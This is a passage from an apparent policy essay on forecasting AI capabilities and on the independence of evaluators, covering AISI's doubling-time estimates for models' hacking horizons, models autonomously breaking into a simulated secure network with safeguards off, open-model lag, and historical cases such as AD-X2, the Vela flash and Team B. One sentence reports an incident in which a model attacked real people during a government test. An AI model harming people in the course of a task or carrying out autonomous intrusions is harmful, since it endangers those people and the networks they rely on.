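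Lighthill expected that over the next 25 years A and C would move closer to the fields they served, leaving little in the middle. Whether chess programs would stay weak depended on how fast computers improved, and the combinatorial explosion does not determine that rate. If computing power doubles every two years, a program gains a factor of six, and so one more move of depth, about every five years. Over 25 years it gains five moves, each of which makes it noticeably stronger. In May 1997, almost exactly 25 years on, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It used special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. The combinatorial explosion still limited how far ahead it could search, but it did not have to overcome that limit completely to beat a human.

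Lighthill's critics had replied at once. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, defended the middle category as basic research into intelligence. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who had named the field, argued that intelligence was a subject with its own problems, which belonged neither to automation nor to the study of the brain. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and were working on ways round it. McCarthy and Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973.

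I think Lighthill's critics were right about the classification, in the sense that the methods behind today's systems are general, and people apply them to translation, robots and biology. The critics were less convincing about the near future, since Lighthill had correctly said that general-purpose robots were not close.

After Lighthill's report, the council concentrated its support on a few universities, and many researchers left for the United States. The report is usually blamed for this collapse of British AI research, but the department at Edinburgh was already badly divided, and some of the money might have been lost anyway. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers. A government that accepted everything Lighthill wrote about existing systems could still have kept a modest programme going, because a large part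 of the harm in missing a capability is losing the people who could recognise a breakthrough.

### AISI's doubling times

Modern evaluators have results from the same test repeated on many generations of a technology, which ALPAC and Lighthill lacked. AISI uses these results to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model with an 80 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five at tasks that take an expert an hour.

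AISI calculates horizons from its narrow hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

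The two doubling times soon produce very different projections. AISI put the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. The table projects that figure forward using the formula from the start of this section.

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Horizon after one year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
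| Growth in two years | 8-fold | 34-fold |
| Horizon after two years | about 2 hours | about 9 hours |
| Time to reach 8 hours | 39 months | 23 months |

On the slower trend, a model would reach an eight-hour horizon around the end of 2028, and on the faster one, in the summer of 2027. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison slightly exaggerates the trends' error, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. But even if the best model then had twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the faster trend would have reached eight hours only in the spring of 2027, a year after Mythos Preview's results. Most of the AI forecasts that Todd scored also underestimated the pace of progress.

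AISI had said that its curve was "not a future prediction", and it had checked how much the curve depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check is useful, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the curve. AISI's figure was also close to the 4.2 months it derived from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures horizons in software engineering. The agreement provides limited reassurance because both organisations were largely testing the same companies' models, so a surprise in one set of results was likely to be a surprise in the other.

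The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on the starting date. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models' hacking ability with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months if the trend starts in 2019 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2024. Over a year, the first means 2.3-fold growth and the second 4.3-fold. When progress is speeding up, a long record gives a steadier estimate but understates the current rate, while a short record is more up to date but a couple of unusual models can distort it.

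AISI's token limit may also hide some of the growth, because newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens. Officials particularly wanted to know at this point whether the trend had changed, but AISI could not calculate a horizon without the limit. The models succeeded too often on its tasks, the longest of which takes an expert only 12 hours.

### A test that was supposed to last

AISI responded by building harder tests. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. Henry de Zoete,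 AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

This is a strong measurement, because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 probably has a true success rate above 78 per cent on that network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could break into a better-secured network without human help. It also notes that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

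De Zoete's surprise concerned a forecast. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but a simple calculation shows how a forecast based on such failures can go wrong. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 95 per cent. Real models can correct mistakes, so the calculation is only rough, but it shows why a long test can go from impossible to easy within a generation or two. Evaluators who record only complete successes get no warning of this change, but counting the steps completed, as AISI does on The Last Ones, gives some.

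The NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy's design, had itself judged in 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely" by 2027. In an earlier assessment, it had also judged the more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. Zero Energy doesn't refute the 2025 forecast, which was about attacks on real organisations. Somebody has to choose to carry those out, and the targets may fight back. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, so even a real attack of this kind would not show that the NCSC had reasoned badly. But a reader who took "unlikely" as permission to wait had misread it, because the probability was already well above the 10 per cent at which a government should prepare if a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

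### How far behind are open models?

People also extrapolate from the lag between open and closed models. If open models trail by six months, they may infer that anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best in six months. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when each comparison is listed separately.

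| Open model | Tasks | Roughly level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
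| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI and CAISI agree exactly on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison. The eight-month figure came from an older model and a much wider set of tasks, including the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek did especially badly. The comparisons also have different purposes. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while AISI compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. The two groupings give similar lists of models now, but the lists would differ if an American company released the best open model.

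Both open models were also further behind on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, than on short exercises, perhaps because small weaknesses add up over many steps. AISI treats its results on long attacks as weaker evidence, since it has only a few such tests and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. Still, AISI's headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek, whose lag on The Last Ones falls outside that range.

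AISI also found that the gap had narrowed from its range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that the open models were catching up in ability, because a lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Suppose the leading models' time horizon doubled every eight months in 2025 and every 4.7 months afterwards. An eight-month lag in 2025 would then mean that the leading models could handle tasks twice as long as the open models could, and a later lag of five and a half months would mean tasks about 2.25 times as long. The open models would have fallen slightly further behind in ability even though the lag had shortened. This may not be what happened, since AISI's two doubling times cover overlapping periods, but the lag in months alone cannot rule it out.

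The lag in months is still the useful figure for defenders, because AISI treats it as time to prepare before others can get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against using its figures this way, because open developers might not be able to repeat so large a jump. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 that July, it got less far through The Last Ones on average than the first version of Mythos Preview had. By then, though, four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack.

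The lag of open models depends on whether companies choose to publish their models' weights, as well as on the companies' skill. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish theirs, but any of them could stop. If they did, the measured lag would start to grow even as the companies' own abilities kept improving, and a government that watched only open models would overestimate how much time it had.

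## Independence of the assessor

Developers also limit what governments can learn about closed models, since AISI and CAISI can test those models only with permission. An assessor that works by permission has a reason to please whoever grants it. People usually discuss this problem under the single word "independence", but an assessor can depend on others in at least four ways:

1. *The claimant.* Can whoever makes the claim, or a competitor who wants it to fail, control the assessor's evidence, money or access?
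2. *Political superiors.* Can a minister or president change a finding, or punish the people who reached it?
3. *The assessor's own earlier view.* Would the assessor report a result that proved it had been wrong?
4. *Publication.* Can the assessor publish a finding that powerful people would rather keep quiet?

A body can be independent in one way and not in another. When GAO reviewed the X-ray laser, it was independent of the Livermore laboratory, but secrecy rules stopped it from explaining its technical conclusion. The CIA had no reason to favour Iraq, but it rejected evidence about the aluminium tubes because it had already reached a conclusion.

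### The AD-X2 battery additive

In 1953 the US commerce secretary forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, in a dispute over a powder for car batteries. CAISI's successor is part of NIST, which is still in the Commerce Department.

A lead-acid battery produces current by turning material on its plates into fine crystals of lead sulphate, and charging reverses the process. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow large and hard, and it will barely charge. Slow, repeated charging often revives it. From about 1915, salesmen offered additives that were supposed to help. The Bureau began testing them in 1919, never found one that worked, and in 1931 issued a circular condemning them all without naming any brand.

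Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2 in the late 1940s with the support of Merle Randall, a respected retired chemist. According to NIST's official history of the affair, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, AD-X2 was mostly Epsom salts (magnesium sulphate) and Glauber's salts (sodium sulphate). Randall wrote to the Bureau in 1948 to argue that AD-X2 was different. George Vinal, who ran the Bureau's battery work, saw no reason to change the circular. Similar mixtures had always failed, and the Bureau did not normally test products for private companies.

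Vinal's scepticism was reasonable, but he handled the case badly. In January 1949 he added AD-X2 to tests he was already running, found no benefit and told nobody outside the National Bureau of Standards (NBS). That June he was still writing as if no test had taken place. He also sought an opinion on revising the circular from the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that had campaigned against battery additives since the 1920s. In 1950 NBS broke its own rule against naming products and let this group announce that AD-X2 had failed. Ritchie therefore had some grounds for thinking that NBS had prejudged his product and sided with his opponents.

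Allen Astin, who became acting director in 1951, tried to settle the matter with a 1952 test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The staff put AD-X2 in half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's own experts then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Someone guessing would sort all ten correctly only once in 252 attempts on average, so a correct sorting would have been strong evidence for AD-X2. Blinding the test was a good answer to the charge that scientists who had condemned additives for thirty years were prejudiced.

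Ritchie rejected the result anyway. His procedure required the testers to replace some acid with water whenever the acid's density rose above 1.280 times that of water. AD-X2 itself raises the density slightly, so the treated batteries might have received extra water while the untreated ones did not. The Bureau raised the limit to 1.325 and planned to add water to every battery in a group if enough of them exceeded it. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed, but nobody had put the change in writing, and Ritchie called the change "ruinous".

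### The MIT results

Ritchie had meanwhile found an ally on the staff of the Senate's small business committee, which asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. In December 1952 the MIT team reported several differences between treated and untreated batteries. The committee issued a press release in which Keith Laidler, a chemist who had consulted for Ritchie and now consulted for the committee, said the results proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable.

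The committee's press release left out a comment by James Beattie, a member of the MIT team, who could not say whether the effect helped in normal use. MIT's provost had also written that the team had reached no definite conclusion about the product's commercial value. MIT was independent of Ritchie but did not control how the committee presented the team's work.

The two laboratories had contradicted each other less than the newspapers thought. MIT had found evidence of an effect, but the committee had announced a useful product. MIT had used very dilute acid, found only in a nearly flat battery. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. Ordinary Epsom and Glauber's salts did the same.

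### The dismissal of Allen Astin

In February 1953 the Post Office used the Bureau's tests to bar Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. The new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Martin (2025) recounts that Weeks pressed the postmaster general to suspend the order. On 24 March Weeks's department asked Astin to resign, and he did. Weeks complained that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

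Senators made a similar argument at hearings in June, asking why experienced businessmen kept buying AD-X2 if it did nothing. The Bureau's scientists had a plausible answer. The instructions told customers to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, which often revives a battery without any powder. Customers who treated every battery had no untreated ones for comparison. But Astin would not speculate in public about why customers were satisfied, because the Bureau had not studied them. The committee's final report treated the question of whether AD-X2 worked as unresolved.

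By then scientists had forced Weeks to retreat. Nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, which would have damaged several military projects. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) describes how Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, set up a committee to investigate and urged the society to respond. The Bureau's Visiting Committee, an oversight body created by Congress, demanded Astin's return. On 17 April Weeks agreed to keep him on while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's work.

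The Academy's eleven-member committee fully supported the Bureau. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quotes the committee's verdict that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that the evidence supported its view of AD-X2 as "without merit".

The Academy's verdict probably did not save Astin's job. According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, Weeks announced on 21 August that Astin would stay, and the Academy did not release its findings until October. Weeks never officially accepted that the Bureau was right about AD-X2. The Post Office dropped its order against Ritchie, partly because the senators had said the question was open, and Ritchie kept selling AD-X2. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory, and the evidence supports that description, because the Bureau kept its independence but did not persuade the government of its conclusion.

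Most of the Bureau's protections existed before the dispute. The military needed its staff, and the Visiting Committee had members whom Weeks could not easily ignore. Others could also check its results, because it had published them and anyone could buy and test AD-X2. An agency with a few dozen employees and secret findings would have had much less protection. The affair still harmed the Bureau, as it was one reason the government moved about 2,000 of the Bureau's staff to new military laboratories.

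### The Vela flash

A government can avoid a fight with its own experts by asking outsiders, but it usually chooses the outsiders and writes their instructions.

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air appears to flash twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball, then becomes transparent as it cools. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, all from confirmed nuclear explosions. Up to about 7 per cent of such signals could still be false alarms, by the same formula that gave an upper bound for Kimi K3's 41 failures. Secret tests are also much rarer than the open tests that made up most of the record, so there was more reason to doubt that an unexplained flash was nuclear than 41 successes out of 41 might suggest.

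The main suspects were Israel and South Africa. A test by either would have been very awkward for President Carter, who had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority and had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, convened nine outside scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT.

The Ruina panel focused on a mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors. The ratio between their readings should stay constant for a distant explosion, but it changed during the second flash. This suggested a source close to the satellite, and the panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Aircraft had found no fallout. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it could not rule one out.

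Analysts at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought an explosion much more likely. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that seemed to come from an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, but the panel considered that evidence ambiguous. Los Alamos and Sandia had interests of their own, since they had helped build the satellites' instruments. Carter also heard the dissenters' view, and in February 1980 he wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb.

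Later research has favoured the dissenters. In 2017 Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer pointed out that the same satellite had shown a similar mismatch in every confirmed explosion it recorded, though the mismatch had started later in those flashes. This greatly weakens the panel's main argument. If the satellite showed a mismatch in every explosion, seeing one is no evidence against an explosion, and only its early start needs explaining. In 2018 they added that sheep slaughtered in Australia soon after the flash had traces of radioactive iodine in their thyroids, which wind and rain could have brought from the suspected site. No government has admitted to a test, but an explosion now seems the better explanation.

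None of this shows that the panel was dishonest. Its members included Richard Garwin, who had publicly opposed an earlier president's plans for a supersonic airliner, and nobody has produced evidence that the White House told them what to conclude. But the White House influenced the inquiry through the panel's instructions and the release of its results. Press told the panel to look for technical faults and natural causes as well as signs of a bomb, and the panel confined itself to technical evidence. Intelligence that a country was preparing a test would have raised the estimated probability of an explosion before anyone looked at the sensor data. The White House also released a version of the panel's report in 1980, while the Naval Research Laboratory's report stayed secret, so the public could read the case for a meteoroid in detail but not the best case for a bomb.

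### Team B

The missile gap had been an overestimate, but for much of the 1960s American intelligence agencies underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. By the mid-1970s the president's outside advisers on intelligence suspected the CIA of groupthink. Analysts who share an office, a boss and assumptions may all make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like evidence that they are right.

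In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let three teams of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. Two examined Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims and is the one most people mean by Team B.

Team B made a good criticism when it argued that the CIA's analysts counted weapons carefully but tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B's own forecasts were often poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. When it found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Evidence of such a system would also have supported Team B's view, so neither result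 could have counted against it.

Team B acknowledged in its report that its members were known for taking a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. In 1978 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that selecting such members had predetermined the outcome. Suppose a team selected in this way would raise the alarm 95 per cent of the time if a threat were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so the government would learn almost nothing from it about whether the threat was real. The team's arguments could still be useful, because anyone can check them regardless of the team's opinions.

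A defence lawyer can be one-sided because a court also has an opposing advocate and a judge. The Team B exercise had neither, though its defenders justify Team B's one-sidedness by comparing it to a defence lawyer's. The CIA's analysts were trying to write a balanced estimate, not to argue the opposite view. Someone also leaked Team B's conclusions to the press before Carter took office.

Bush could have added a team that suspected the CIA of exaggerating the threat, or chosen the outsiders for their skills rather than their opinions. He could also have asked both sides to write down what they expected to see within two years, since nobody in 1976 could quickly check a forecast for 1984.

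### CAISI and the order to stop publishing

The Bureau of Standards could defend its work on AD-X2 in public because it had published it. CAISI has lost much of its freedom to do the same. On 10 June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading AI models. CAISI still published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

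Accurate reports can give a misleading picture if someone chooses which ones to release. Suppose a centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds a serious weakness in four of each, and may publish only the Chinese results. Readers will learn of four weak models, all Chinese. CAISI's July reports included scores for American models as a comparison, so readers could see how well those models did on the tasks CAISI chose. But a comparison designed to measure a Chinese model is unlikely to cover every weakness an American one might have.

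Officials had already used CAISI's results to promote American products. In September 2025, when the centre published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation supported the first statement, but tests of one company's models could not support the second, which was a judgement about all foreign AI. Lutnick's praise for a finding he liked is much less alarming than Weeks's attack on one he disliked, but it also shows an agency's staff which results their superiors want.

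There is no sign that anyone altered CAISI's figures. An agency that wanted to belittle Chinese models would probably have judged GLM-5.2's coding less favorably.

The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News. One possible reason for the order is that a detailed report could show criminals which model to use for an attack. That is a reason to withhold some hacking results, at least until defenders have prepared, but not everything. Under the order, the public can still see the test scores that developers publish about their own models, but not the assessor's results.

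The centre's leadership has also moved closer to the president. ABC News reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Kratsios now helps to run the body that tests models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which he had publicly accused of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an American model.

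Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre needs money, since its budget is only $10 million, and a larger one would let it run better tests. But the White House could also decide who hears the results.

Cairncross's office has already withheld documents about the voluntary testing framework. According to The Information, it did so despite the administration's September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for the documents.

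CAISI is also not fully independent of developers, because it relies on their cooperation. Scale AI, which built the DualChem test with CAISI, is another possible source of influence, because Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025.

### AISI and voluntary access

AISI has more freedom to publish. On 23 October AISI (2026) published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a British test. This was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose cooperation AISI needs, and for AISI itself, which had designed the test. AISI had earlier published its own failures that contributed to the incident. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has held back other criticism, but it clearly publishes some findings that might offend a developer.

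However, AISI is part of a government department, and ministers can change its priorities. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Deciding what an assessor studies is different from telling it what to find, but its reports will still omit any problem it is not allowed to study.

AISI's greatest weakness is that it has no legal right to test a model before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that AISI had been absent from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible.

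On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as a second blow to AISI within a month. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. An official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

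The American reason has some merit, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it is another place from which it could leak. But AISI had tested such models for years, and excluding it makes a missed capability more likely. If each country's evaluators had a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous ability, one team alone would miss it 30 per cent of the time, while two independent teams would both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. Testing in sequence also leaves the second team less time before release. British hospitals and banks may face the same attacks as American ones.

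The restriction seems to have been brief. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters account of a *Telegraph* report, dated 11 October, that the administration had dropped its request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had confirmed this. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off. This normally requires the developer's help, so at least OpenAI was cooperating.

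### Should evaluators have a legal right of access?

With a right of access, AISI would not need to stay on good terms with the companies it judges. Under a voluntary system, a developer can withdraw after a harsh report or submit only the models it expects to do well. A company that refuses testing also avoids the delay and bad publicity that a cooperative rival accepts. Food inspectors can inspect a restaurant without its permission, partly because restaurants with the worst hygiene would be the least likely to agree.

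The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, and sometimes their source code, to evaluate them. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, so it might not have applied to a model like Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

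The main practical objection is that a law can force a company to hand over a model but cannot make it helpful. Drawing out a model's full capabilities often depends on the developer's engineers, who know which settings work best and can remove safeguards. A company acting under compulsion might do the legal minimum, and the evaluator could miss a capability that a more cooperative arrangement would have revealed. The law would therefore have to specify what access includes, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests, enough computing time, and a technical contact who must answer questions. In return, developers could reasonably ask for safeguards such as strict security rules for evaluators and a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but they should not be able to veto the findings.

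A British law alone would not have settled the September dispute, because the obstacle was a request from Washington. A company whose British legal duty conflicted with its own government's wishes might have delayed its British launch. Britain would also need an agreement with the United States on when AISI gets a model, how it must protect it, and what both governments may publish. The agreement should be public. Otherwise an official could change the terms in a private phone call, and outsiders would not know why a report had not appeared.
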